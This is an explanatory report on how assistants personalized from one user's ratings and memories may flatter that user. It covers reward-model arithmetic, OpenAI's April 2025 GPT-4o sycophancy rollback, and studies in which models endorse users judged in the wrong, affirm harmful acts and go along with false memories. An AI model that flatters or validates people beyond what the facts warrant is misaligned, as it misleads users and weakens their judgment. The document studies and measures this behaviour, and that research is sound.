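# Personalizing AI assistants from one user's ratings and memories, and the risk of flattery tailored to that user

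## What an assistant can learn from one user

Personalizing an AI assistant means adapting its replies to the user. Two people can ask ChatGPT or Claude the same question and get different answers because the system holds some record of each of them, such as their work, their diet, how long they like answers to be, and which replies they approved of. Most of this is useful. A vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas should not have to mention meat every evening. But the same record also contains evidence of what the user likes to be told. Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation beyond what the facts or merits warrant, and an assistant that has learned enough about one user could produce sycophancy fitted to that user, which is called tailored flattery here.

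How serious the risk is depends, to begin with, on what the records contain and how they get from storage into a reply.

### Ratings, comparisons and stored memories

A rating is a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single reply, with no reason attached. A novelist who gives a thumbs up to a critique of her manuscript may have liked a sharp remark about chapter three or praise such as "luminous", and the log would be the same in both cases. A rating also doesn't compare the reply with an alternative, so a thumbs down can mean that the answer was bad or that the user would have disliked any answer to that question.

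Companies still want this data. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give several reasons in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*: users rate replies for free, while annotators charge; satisfied users are good for business; and user feedback may help companies tailor replies to each person's tastes.

A comparison is a user's choice between two replies to the same prompt. Because the prompt is the same, an assistant can learn more about the replies from this choice than from a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, though it still doesn't learn the user's reasons. Comparisons from ordinary users are scarcer than thumbs ratings. Williams and colleagues observe that providers generally get thumbs ratings from these users, and that developers have usually relied on paid annotators for training feedback. However, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with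 sycophancy* (2025) lists side-by-side preferences among the measures the company collects when it tests a new model with a small number of users.

A stored memory is text about the user, such as a fact, preference or summary, that the assistant keeps and can use in later conversations. It doesn't rate any reply, but it can hold far more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. According to Mint's *ChatGPT may know more about you than you can actually realise*, a news report on the study, ChatGPT had created about 96% of the entries without an explicit request, and about 84% traced directly to something the user had said. About 28% contained personal data, such as details of health, relationships or location. The researchers classed 52% as psychological insights, meaning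 personality traits, motivations, goals and states of mind. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, so these shares may not hold for ChatGPT users in general. Still, a note about a user's ambitions would be more useful for flattering them than a count of their ratings.

### How a record reaches a reply

A language model can be seen as a policy, a probability distribution over possible replies to a prompt. The prompt is everything the model reads before it replies, including text the user never sees.

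One way a record can affect replies is by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how probable each reply is. Training on feedback makes replies like the approved ones more probable and replies like the rejected ones less probable. The change lasts, and it affects every user who shares those weights. Williams and colleagues trained a model this way repeatedly, using language models to simulate users. In each round, they collected conversations with the current model, selected those with especially positive or negative feedback, and updated the weights with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method designed for individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels rather than paired comparisons.

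The system can also use a user's record to choose among replies the model has already written. It generates several candidates, scores each by how much the user is likely to prefer it, and shows only the highest-scoring one. The model's weights don't change, but if the scoring differs between users, they will get different replies from the same model.

Finally, the assistant can add text about the user to the prompt. It retrieves a line such as "the user is vegetarian" and includes it with the question, which changes the probabilities of the model's possible replies. This works immediately and needs no training. Deleting the line ends its influence unless the same fact is stored elsewhere, such as in an old chat.

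Each kind of record can be used in training or in a prompt. Comparisons usually go into training, but a model can also read them in its prompt. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that finds the three past comparisons whose prompts most resemble the new one and shows them to a language model, which then predicts what the user will prefer. Memories can also become training data, though they are mostly used in the prompt.

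### Reward models and reinforcement learning from human feedback

Both training and selection call for a score on replies that nobody has rated yet. A reward model supplies one. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number r, which is higher the more people are predicted to like the reply. Developers commonly fit it to comparisons with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

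P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan. Reply A praises the plan warmly and scores 1.5. Reply B points out that the plan omits the cost of staff and scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose the praise 73 times in 100. A difference of 2 would give 0.88, and a difference of 0 would give an even chance. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, because the probability depends only on the difference.

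Fitting the model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, a developer minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual choice. In the example, the model gave the praise a probability of 0.73, so this loss is about 0.31 if the user picks the praise and about 1.31 if he picks the criticism. Less probable choices cause larger corrections. Picking the praise moves the score difference in its favor by an amount proportional to 0.27, while picking the criticism moves it the other way by an amount proportional to 0.73.

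Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the scores to train the policy. For ChatGPT, OpenAI says it starts with a model pre-trained on text and fine-tunes it on ideal responses written by people or existing models. The model then responds to prompts, reward signals rate the responses, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, covering things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the resulting model.

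A reward model's scores depend on whose choices it is fitted to. Standard practice, according to Dong and colleagues, is to assume that people have much the same preferences and merge their data. Suppose 70 of 100 users choose the praise for the business plan and 30 choose the criticism. If the developer keeps every choice as a data point, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, because σ(0.85) is 0.7. Praise then scores higher for all 100 users, including the 30 who wanted to hear about the cost of staff. Taking a majority vote first would remove the 30 choices for criticism before fitting. Both methods produce a pooled reward model, which does not distinguish between users. A personal reward model, r(x, y, u), takes the user u as an input as well as the prompt x and the reply y, so it can rank the same two replies differently for different people.

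### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of what can happen when pooled user ratings are added to the training reward. On Thursday, April 24, 2025, it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, finishing the next day. The updated model flattered users and, by OpenAI's description, also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

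OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from the week of the rollback, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller post on May 2 explained that the update had combined several changes, including ways to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial individually. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company added that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable responses, and that this likely amplified the shift.

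OpenAI did not publish the signals' weights or say how it combines them, but a simple weighted sum shows how adding a new signal can weaken the effect of an existing one that nobody has changed. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.2 and 0.9. On the primary signal alone, the candid reply leads by 0.4. Adding the thumbs signal with weight w shrinks that lead by 0.7w. Once w exceeds about 0.57, the flattering reply has the higher total, and training will push the policy towards it.

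OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it launched the update because of the positive user signals. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a reply that won approval by flattering could count as a success both in training and in the trial meant to catch training's mistakes.

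OpenAI had seen some cases in which user memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. Its post contains no figures on either point.

OpenAI updated one model for everyone instead of fitting a reward to each user, so even someone who had only ever rewarded blunt answers got the flattering model. OpenAI remarked that a single default cannot capture every preference among 500 million weekly users. The episode is good evidence that ratings in bulk can favor agreeableness, because OpenAI has the data and thinks so, although it never published an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. The episode is not evidence about a reward fitted to one person.

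A pooled reward can still produce different replies for different users, because the policy responds to whatever the prompt reveals about the user. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a policy trained on a single signal learned to behave differently with different kinds of people. As part of its remedy, OpenAI also promised more personalization, including a choice of default personalities and real-time feedback that would let users directly influence their own interactions.

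### What providers do with ratings and memories in late 2026

Memory has advanced the most. ChatGPT's first version of it, from April 2024, was a list of notes that the model saved during a conversation when given a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* reports that from April 2025 a background process also compiled memories from a user's chat history without being asked, and that in 2026 a more capable version of that process became the basis of the whole system. OpenAI illustrates the benefit with a user who wants to fill some free days in Singapore after a work trip. Without memory, the model produces a general tourist itinerary, while with it the itinerary favors wildlife and photography, avoids cramped seating at dinner and requires a hotel with strong air conditioning. In *Dreaming*, OpenAI judges memory by whether it carries useful context forward,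 follows preferences and stays current, but a reply that used the same knowledge to flatter the user could meet all three criteria.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. ChatGPT decides which information is relevant to a reply. Users can read and correct a summary, though it is incomplete. Under some replies, they can also see which sources contributed and mark one as relevant or not relevant. Marking a source is a kind of rating, but it rates the use of a memory rather than the quality of the reply. OpenAI may also use remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on.

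Claude can similarly search a user's earlier conversations and carry remembered context into new ones, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Memory is on by default on the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Claude saves certain sensitive topics only if the user turns on a setting for them, and it never stores some others, including criminal history and immigration status.

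Ratings mostly go from the user to the company. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that a thumbs up or down may send the entire conversation to training, even when the user has opted out of training in general. Anthropic also stores the entire related conversation when someone gives a thumbs up or down, along with any custom styles or conversation preferences. A rating may therefore give the company much more than one bit of information, but OpenAI says it uses this data to improve its models and does not mention a separate reward for the person who gave the rating.

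ChatGPT Pulse, which researched topics for a user overnight and presented them as cards in the morning, came closer to a personal feedback loop. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, a user's thumbs ratings on the cards were among the signals used to choose that user's later topics, and users could view and delete their feedback history. At launch, OpenAI promised that a user's guidance would make Pulse more personal over time. However, the ratings influenced which topics came up, and OpenAI mentions no reward model behind that choice. In mid-2026, OpenAI announced that it was replacing Pulse with scheduled tasks.

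Replika, a companion app in which each user talks to their own AI character, makes the boldest claim. It tells users, "By voting and reacting to messages, your AI learns and adapts!" If a character seems different after an update, Replika advises the user to keep reacting consistently until it feels like itself again. Replika does not say how the adaptation works. The votes might change a prompt, a ranking of candidate replies or a set of weights. Elsewhere, Replika says that feedback improves conversations for both the individual and the whole community, so at least some of the feedback seems to be pooled across users.

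None of these companies says in these statements that it fits a reward model to an individual user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for September 21 to October 30 also announce no feature that fits replies to a user's own ratings. The statements cover only OpenAI, Anthropic and Replika, not Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI, and companies may use training methods that they do not describe to customers. On the public record, then, the personal reward model is a research method, and memory is the established way for a person's history to change the replies they get from ChatGPT and Claude.

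## What makes flattery specific to one person

Flattery is tailored to a user only if it depends on who is asking. The flattering version of GPT-4o went to everyone, so a user who got gushing praise for a weak business plan that week had little reason to blame her own ratings.

Two conditions define it. The assistant's agreement, praise or validation must exceed what the facts or merits warrant, and this must happen more often with the user's own record than it would with someone else's. For a user u, the size of the effect is a difference between two rates:

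T(u) = P(unwarranted agreement | u's questions, u's record) − P(unwarranted agreement | u's questions, another person's record)

Suppose a novelist submits 100 passages that all need more work. When the assistant has her own ratings and memories, it tells her that 40 of the passages are finished. When it has other writers' ratings and memories instead, it calls 25 of the same passages finished. Her tailored flattery is the difference, 15 percentage points, and the other 25 points are sycophancy she would have received anyway. For a user who has rewarded blunt criticism, the difference could be negative. It is worth calculating for each person because the average over many users could be zero even if half of them get more flattery and half get less.

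### Exchanging one record for another

A tester can easily swap stored memories by replacing the text about one user with text about another and asking the same question again. If the assistant uses a personal reward model to select replies, the tester can substitute another person's reward model. If a company has trained the assistant's weights on one user's ratings, the tester needs a second copy trained on someone else's, which costs much more.

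Removing the record would be simpler than substituting another person's, but it would mix the effect of information about the user with the effect of having a long context. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that some models became more agreeable after reading long synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the user. Using another person's record keeps that effect in both halves of the comparison. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison between the asker's own profile (matched) and a different person's (mismatched), and only the matched profile clearly raised unwarranted agreement.

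The result also depends on whose record is swapped in. If nearly every record shows that the user likes praise, swapping two at random will change the assistant's responses very little, even though it is flattering each user because of what it has read. A tester can detect this flattery by including some records from people who clearly prefer criticism.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, treat ordinary sycophancy in a similar way. On their account, a model is sycophantic if it would have answered differently had the user leaned the other way. They take a question such as whether video games make children smarter, add a phrase that leans towards yes or no, and compare how often the model answers yes:

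S = log₁₀ [ (P(yes | user leans yes) + τ) / (P(yes | user leans no) + τ) ]

The constant τ is tiny and only prevents division by zero. A model that answers yes 80% of the time when the user leans yes, and 20% of the time when the user leans no, scores log₁₀ 4, or about 0.6. A model that ignores the lean scores 0. The score works on disputed questions because nobody has to know the right answer. However, Bhalla and Gligorić change what the user says in the question, while exchanging records keeps the question the same and changes what the assistant knows about the person asking.

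A new record can also change an answer for good reasons. *BASIL* (2025), a paper on measuring sycophancy, points out that a changed prompt may contain valid evidence, so a changed answer may be a rational update. If a stored memory says that a user is a pharmacist, the assistant has more reason to trust her account of a drug interaction than if it says she is a plumber. T(u) therefore counts only unwarranted agreement. An evaluator has to use the facts about the real user to decide what agreement is warranted, and apply the same standard whichever record the assistant was given.

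### What tailored flattery is not

Agreeing with someone who is right is warranted agreement, however much the person enjoys it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives an arithmetic example. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model echoes the claim, that is sycophantic agreement, while echoing a correct claim is genuine agreement. Most of what people ask an assistant can't be checked against a known answer, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues label claims as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable because they concern the user's own experience. They also name the opposite error, inappropriate pushback, in which a model strongly challenges a valid claim. This can do serious harm, for example by discouraging a correct medical decision. A developer could reduce T(u) by making an assistant disagree with everyone more often, but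 the assistant would then also disagree with some people who are right.

Adapting tone is not flattery either, as long as the assessment stays the same. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) describes the ideal as adapting how a model communicates while keeping it accurate whatever the user believes. For example, an assistant can gently tell a nervous speaker that her slides make the main result hard to find, and give her impatient colleague the same criticism briefly.

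Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a self-image; the reply shifts towards that cue; and the shift weakens the reply's grounding in fact, its scrutiny of the user's premises, its handling of uncertainty or some similar quality. By this rule, a friendly style alone isn't sycophantic, but replacing a correction with praise is, and so is leaving the correction out, even if every remaining sentence is true. If the assistant tells the nervous speaker only that her color scheme is lovely, she will go into the meeting with the result still buried.

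Personal wording is also a poor guide to whether flattery is specific to one person. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two replies to someone who wants to put all his retirement savings into one cryptocurrency. One calls it a great idea, and the other calls it a great idea given his expertise in finance and close attention to the market. Du and colleagues regard the second as more personalized and expect it to do more harm, because it would increase his confidence as well as approve his plan. They offer this as a proposition for others to test. The distinction is useful, but it concerns how a reply flatters someone, while T(u) concerns how often. T(u) would be zero if the assistant would have endorsed the plan for anybody and changed only the compliment to suit each person's profession. A full evaluation should therefore record how strongly each reply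 flatters as well as whether it does.

An assistant can misuse personal information without flattering the user. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) divides over-personalization into irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy. Mentioning a user's marathon in answer to a question about tax counts as irrelevance. The sycophancy category includes a case in which the user refers to a memory the assistant doesn't have and the assistant goes along with it. This is sycophantic, but it isn't tailored to the user if the assistant would confirm any false memory for anyone.

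Tailored flattery can occur without the purpose that deliberate manipulation involves. Du and colleagues describe a human flatterer as wanting a promotion or a sale and choosing his compliments accordingly, but they attribute sycophancy in AI systems to training data and optimization objectives. A system that makes previously approved replies more likely could produce tailored flattery without representing any aim of deceiving the user. Manipulation can also occur without flattery, as when a system built to keep someone talking frightens him or makes him feel guilty for leaving. The two overlap when someone designs an assistant to exploit a person's vanity, but T(u) can't distinguish flattery that was designed from flattery that training produced by accident.

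### Agreement sycophancy and perspective sycophancy

A record of a user's ratings and memories can lead an assistant to echo the user's good opinion of himself, his opinions about the world, or both in the same reply. Jain and colleagues call the first agreement sycophancy, which they define as excessive mirroring of a user's positive self-image through overly agreeable or flattering replies. They call the second perspective sycophancy, which is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. For example, an assistant that blames inflation on corporate greed when answering one user and on government spending when answering another may be showing perspective sycophancy, even if it compliments neither of them.

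The two need different evidence. To measure agreement sycophancy, Jain and colleagues adapted ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged all ten posters to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it never suggested that the user had done anything wrong. The forum's verdict gives the researchers a standard that does not come from the user, though it isn't a fact in the way that 18 − 12 = 6 is.

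To measure perspective sycophancy, Jain and colleagues asked models to explain one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Participants then rated how closely each explanation matched their own political views, on a scale from 1 to 4. These ratings measure how closely a reply mirrors the user's views but not whether the mirroring is excessive, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge depends on a normative judgment. A change in the ratings after an exchange of records would therefore satisfy the second condition for tailored flattery, but on its own it would show only personalization. Satisfying the first condition would require a further argument, for instance that the explanation left out an objection that any fair account would include.

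### Hard cases

A man three weeks into learning the guitar uploads a recording and says that he needs a boost. An honest assistant can usually find some encouragement to give. Here, it tells him that he kept a steady rhythm through the whole verse, which is hard at this stage. If that is true, the praise is warranted. The assistant's note that he is a beginner changes what counts as good, so praising him more than a professional who played the same verse is not in itself flattery. But telling him that he could be performing by summer would be flattery, and so would keeping quiet about a wrist position that will injure him.

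**A user asks never to be contradicted.** Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a user who plans to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency. After the assistant objects once, he replies that he has done his research and only wants help finding good rates. In the reply they label sycophantic, the assistant says he has clearly thought it through and lists lenders. They say it should instead acknowledge his autonomy, continue to express concern, and help him search only after examining the plan.

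Withholding the lenders seems to go too far, since he is entitled to borrow money and the information is ordinary. The assistant could list some banks and their rates without endorsing his research, and add one sentence about what he would owe if the price halved. If he has saved an instruction never to be contradicted and the assistant therefore praises his research, both conditions hold, and his own instruction caused the flattery. That instruction may give the assistant a reason to stay quiet, but it doesn't improve the plan.

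**A contested political question has no agreed answer.** Suppose two users, one on the left and one on the right, ask whether a wealth tax is a good idea. The assistant knows their politics and tells each of them that their side is correct. No fact shows that either answer is wrong, but the question and the evidence were the same, so the users' politics must have decided the answers. By presenting those answers as judgments on the merits, the assistant expressed unwarranted confidence tailored to each user.

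Now suppose the assistant tells one user, "Since you care most about reducing inequality, you would probably support it, though economists disagree about how much money it would raise." It can say the equivalent to the other user, and both statements can be true. The record has changed the reply without determining what the assistant claims about the tax. For claims that rest on faith or moral values, Bhattacharjee and colleagues ask for respectful engagement that neither validates nor challenges them. This is safer, but it would not help someone who wants to know what her own principles imply.

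**A model can flatter a person whose claim is correct.** Suppose a user who loves praise proposes a sound fix for her company's delivery problem, and the assistant tells her that it's sound. The agreement is warranted, even though her past ratings and memories made the assistant more likely to agree. If it also calls her a visionary, the agreement is still genuine but the praise is excessive. For this reason, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* defines sycophantic praise separately from sycophantic agreement.

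A single reply to a good idea can't show whether a user is getting tailored flattery. A tester would also have to see how the assistant responds to her bad ideas. If half her ideas are good, and the assistant praises 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones, a praised idea has only a 51% chance of being good. If it praised only 30% of the bad ones, that chance would be 76%. Flattering her bad ideas therefore also makes the praise for her good ones nearly useless to her.

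### Who may call agreement excessive

*Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, a position paper by Tolety, Mika and colleagues, argues that developers should make more of the decisions about what is warranted in these cases than they do now, by clearly separating personalization from sycophancy. Ratings and engagement measures reward replies the user liked, whether those replies suited her needs or only her opinions, so a system that optimizes for them may learn to agree with her.

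Tolety and colleagues rank the risk of flattery by the type of question. It is lowest for objective questions, where the correct answer is the same for everyone and only the style should vary. On ambiguous questions, a model can emphasize whatever evidence suits the user. The risk is highest for subjective questions, because there is no true answer to compare the response with and so detect a slant. Even a model's expressions of doubt can become sycophantic if they match the user's apparent certainty rather than the strength of the evidence.

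They ask whether agreement on a subjective question has to be sycophantic, and whether a model should always stay neutral or abstain, but they give no rule. They also place personalization and sycophancy on a spectrum, which is hard to reconcile with their call for a clear separation between the two. Swapping records can show how far a reply depends on the person, but not where on that spectrum the acceptable part ends.

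They respond to the argument that no intervention is needed because users will notice flattery and leave for a better product. They reply that the line is often too blurry for an individual to see, that some employees can use only the model their company has chosen, and that social media companies optimized for engagement and ended up with echo chambers even though users were free to leave. These replies don't address a user who notices the flattery, understands it and wants it anyway.

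For that user, intervention looks paternalistic. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, leaves open when a system may resist a person's stated or short-term preferences for the sake of their longer-term good. It also leaves open who has the standing to define that good, listing individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), a paper on inferring users' motivations from their behavior, adds that AI systems often phrase their output authoritatively, which hides the subjective judgments in it. An assistant that tells a retired teacher that his memoir isn't ready may be presenting a matter of taste as fact. He wrote it for his grandchildren, and he might reasonably question the assistant's standing to judge it.

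The charge of paternalism is strong when a person has explicitly asked for something and knows what he is giving up, but much weaker when the system has inferred the wish from his ratings. If he gives a kind review a thumbs up, the company learns that he liked the review. He has not asked to be misled about his next chapter, so an assistant that declines to mislead him overrides only a guess about his preferences. Because tailored flattery usually starts from such guesses, the charge applies to fewer cases than it first seems to.

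People's approval is also hard to interpret. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 paper on conversations in which an assistant may weaken its user's control over their own life, suggests that approval of such conversations could reflect either a weakness of short-term preferences as a training signal or a robust human desire to defer. The paper focuses on interactions that users would themselves regret. Regret is an attractive standard because it leaves the judgment to the user, but it comes late, and someone who never hears that their plan was bad may never regret it.

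One reasonable approach lets the user decide how and when the assistant disagrees, including asking for no criticism today, but the user's preferences don't change what is true or whether a plan is weak. This approach gives less guidance on questions of value, and people who accept it will still disagree about how many opposing views a user ought to hear.

### The argument in four premises

The argument below concerns the risk that personal feedback poses for some users, rather than for everyone. Tolety and colleagues make the broader claim that naively maximizing personalization with today's methods will almost inevitably make models mirror their users' beliefs and biases.

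1. Some people reward unwarranted agreement.
2. A few ratings let a system act on that taste, rightly or wrongly.
3. Acting on it raises unwarranted agreement for that person.
4. Nothing corrects the result, so the person's views narrow.

A conflict pair is a comparison in which the more agreeable reply is the worse one. The first premise holds if some people, not necessarily most, regularly pick the agreeable reply in such pairs. But if everyone had this preference to the same degree, a pooled reward model would already capture it, and personal records would add little.

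The second premise includes the words "rightly or wrongly", so it also covers users whom the system misreads. Suppose a user gives a thumbs up to three replies because they are short, and all three happen to praise him. The system may wrongly conclude that he likes praise and flatter him from then on, and that flattery would still depend on his record. The premise fails if a few ratings are too noisy to change the system's behavior, or if the developer makes the system wait for more evidence.

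The third premise may not hold. A system could respond to a user's taste for praise by becoming warmer while assessing their work as strictly as before. It could also give accuracy so much weight that none of the user's preferences could outweigh it. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on what the system optimizes and whether its candidate replies include a flattering one.

The fourth premise contains two claims. The first is that the user receives no correction. However, a friend, a bank manager or a different assistant might correct him, and he may tire of being praised. The second is that the lack of correction narrows the user's beliefs until he is in an echo chamber, where he mostly hears his own views. Perspective sycophancy leads to an echo chamber more directly than agreement sycophancy does. For example, a man whose assistant admires all his poems may become vain about his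 poetry without hearing any less about politics.

The first three premises can be true even if the fourth is false, and the harm would then come from single decisions. For example, the man with the $50,000 loan could lose the money without being in an echo chamber.

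## Whether people reward agreement, and how much they differ

The argument's first premise requires that some people regularly choose the more agreeable reply even when it is worse. Researchers have tested this by examining comparisons people had already made and by running experiments in which people rate a flattering assistant. The experiments support the premise much better than the existing comparisons do, but neither identifies which people have this preference.

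### What people chose in three datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined three datasets of human choices. Chatbot Arena is an open website where users vote for one of two replies, usually written by different models. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies as if they had written the request themselves. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four replies.

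The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept about 41,800 in which the user made at least one claim. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then labeled the validity of each claim and scored each reply from 0, for a strong challenge, to 6, for explicit validation. The validity labels distinguish warranted agreement from sycophancy. In a test on 299 replies, this grading method matched the majority verdict of three of the paper's authors 92% of the time.

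The main measure, the margin, is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable reply minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, these shares were 35.5% and 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 percentage points. The last two rows below use a yes-or-no label for a fault instead of the 0–6 score, so a negative margin there means that people tended to prefer the reply without the fault.

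| Percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Valid claims, user closed to disagreement | +19.3 | +21.8 | +8.6 |
| Valid claims, user open to disagreement | +13.9 | +13.4 | +3.2 |
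| Inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Inappropriate pushback | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

These figures weaken the simple claim that people reward flattery. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie, with both replies equally agreeable. When the replies differed, people preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of that preference was also for agreement the user deserved, since the margin in favor of agreement was positive for valid factual claims in every dataset and larger than the overall margin.

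The closest thing here to a conflict pair is a pair in which the grader flagged only one reply for inappropriate agreement. People chose the flagged reply in about 58% of such pairs in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters reacted more strongly to the opposite fault. When only one reply wrongly challenged a valid claim, they chose it 26% of the time. Some of what looks like a taste for agreement is therefore a dislike of being wrongly corrected, and developers should want assistants to respect that preference.

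Invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena are the major exception. Voters there favored the more validating reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly the other way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an example of a moral request that calls for resistance: a tenant whose landlord ignored black mold for six months plans to ruin the landlord's ratings from several accounts. An assistant can sympathize about the mold without approving of fake reviews. Individual cells are noisy because the paper shows any cell with more than 100 comparisons, but a gap of more than 25 points between two datasets is hard to attribute to noise alone.

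Users who seemed closed to disagreement also showed a stronger preference for validation. The grader rated a user's openness as low if the message signaled a wish for validation, sounded defensive or treated the matter as settled. On claims that nobody could verify, the Chatbot Arena margin in favor of agreement was 17.2 points for these users and 5.3 for open ones. When open users made invalid claims, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the less agreeable reply by 3.5 points, although the other two datasets had small margins in favor of agreement. The openness rating describes a message rather than a person, so the same user may be closed to disagreement in one message and open to it in another.

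Why the datasets differ is unclear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena voters may choose whatever they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may judge with values more explicitly in mind. However, Community Alignment's annotators were instructed to rely solely on their own opinions and preferences, according to the instructions reproduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). They usually picked their own topics too, according to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026). Another possible explanation is that paid annotators who invent a quarrel for a task have less at stake than people in a real one.

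Two other language models used as graders found the same overall direction in all three datasets, but any two graders agreed on which reply was more validating in only 54% to 61% of pairs. A larger weakness is that nobody varied agreeableness on purpose. In Chatbot Arena especially, the more agreeable reply may have come from a better model and won because it was clearer.

Even a weak preference for agreement in the data may become a problem when a developer fits a reward model to it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if a dataset is full of valid claims, it can be right to reward replies that validate them, but a model may still learn that agreement in general is rewarded. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that they are still biased towards sycophancy. They could reduce biases about length, expressions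 of uncertainty and answer position by removing a single direction from a model's internal representation of a reply. This method was not effective against sycophancy, plausibly because such biases are entangled with signals of real quality.

### What happens when people meet a flattering assistant

An experimenter can assign flattery at random, which removes the doubt that people might prefer flattering models because they are better in other ways. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,405 people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*.

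Cheng and colleagues first measured how much 11 models flattered users, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and open models from Meta and DeepSeek. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 48% more often than people did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used, all by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the poster in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

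In two of the three experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model whose replies either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments for which the paper gives percentages, they reported 6% to 9% more trust in the assistant and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. After the live conversations, participants who had talked to the endorsing model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where willingness to make amends fell by 21% and 28%.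 When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

This is strong evidence for the first premise, because participants gave higher ratings to the reply that left them worse at judging their own conduct. Training an assistant on those ratings would teach it to excuse people. Neither a friendlier, more human tone nor being told that a person had written the reply changed how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends.

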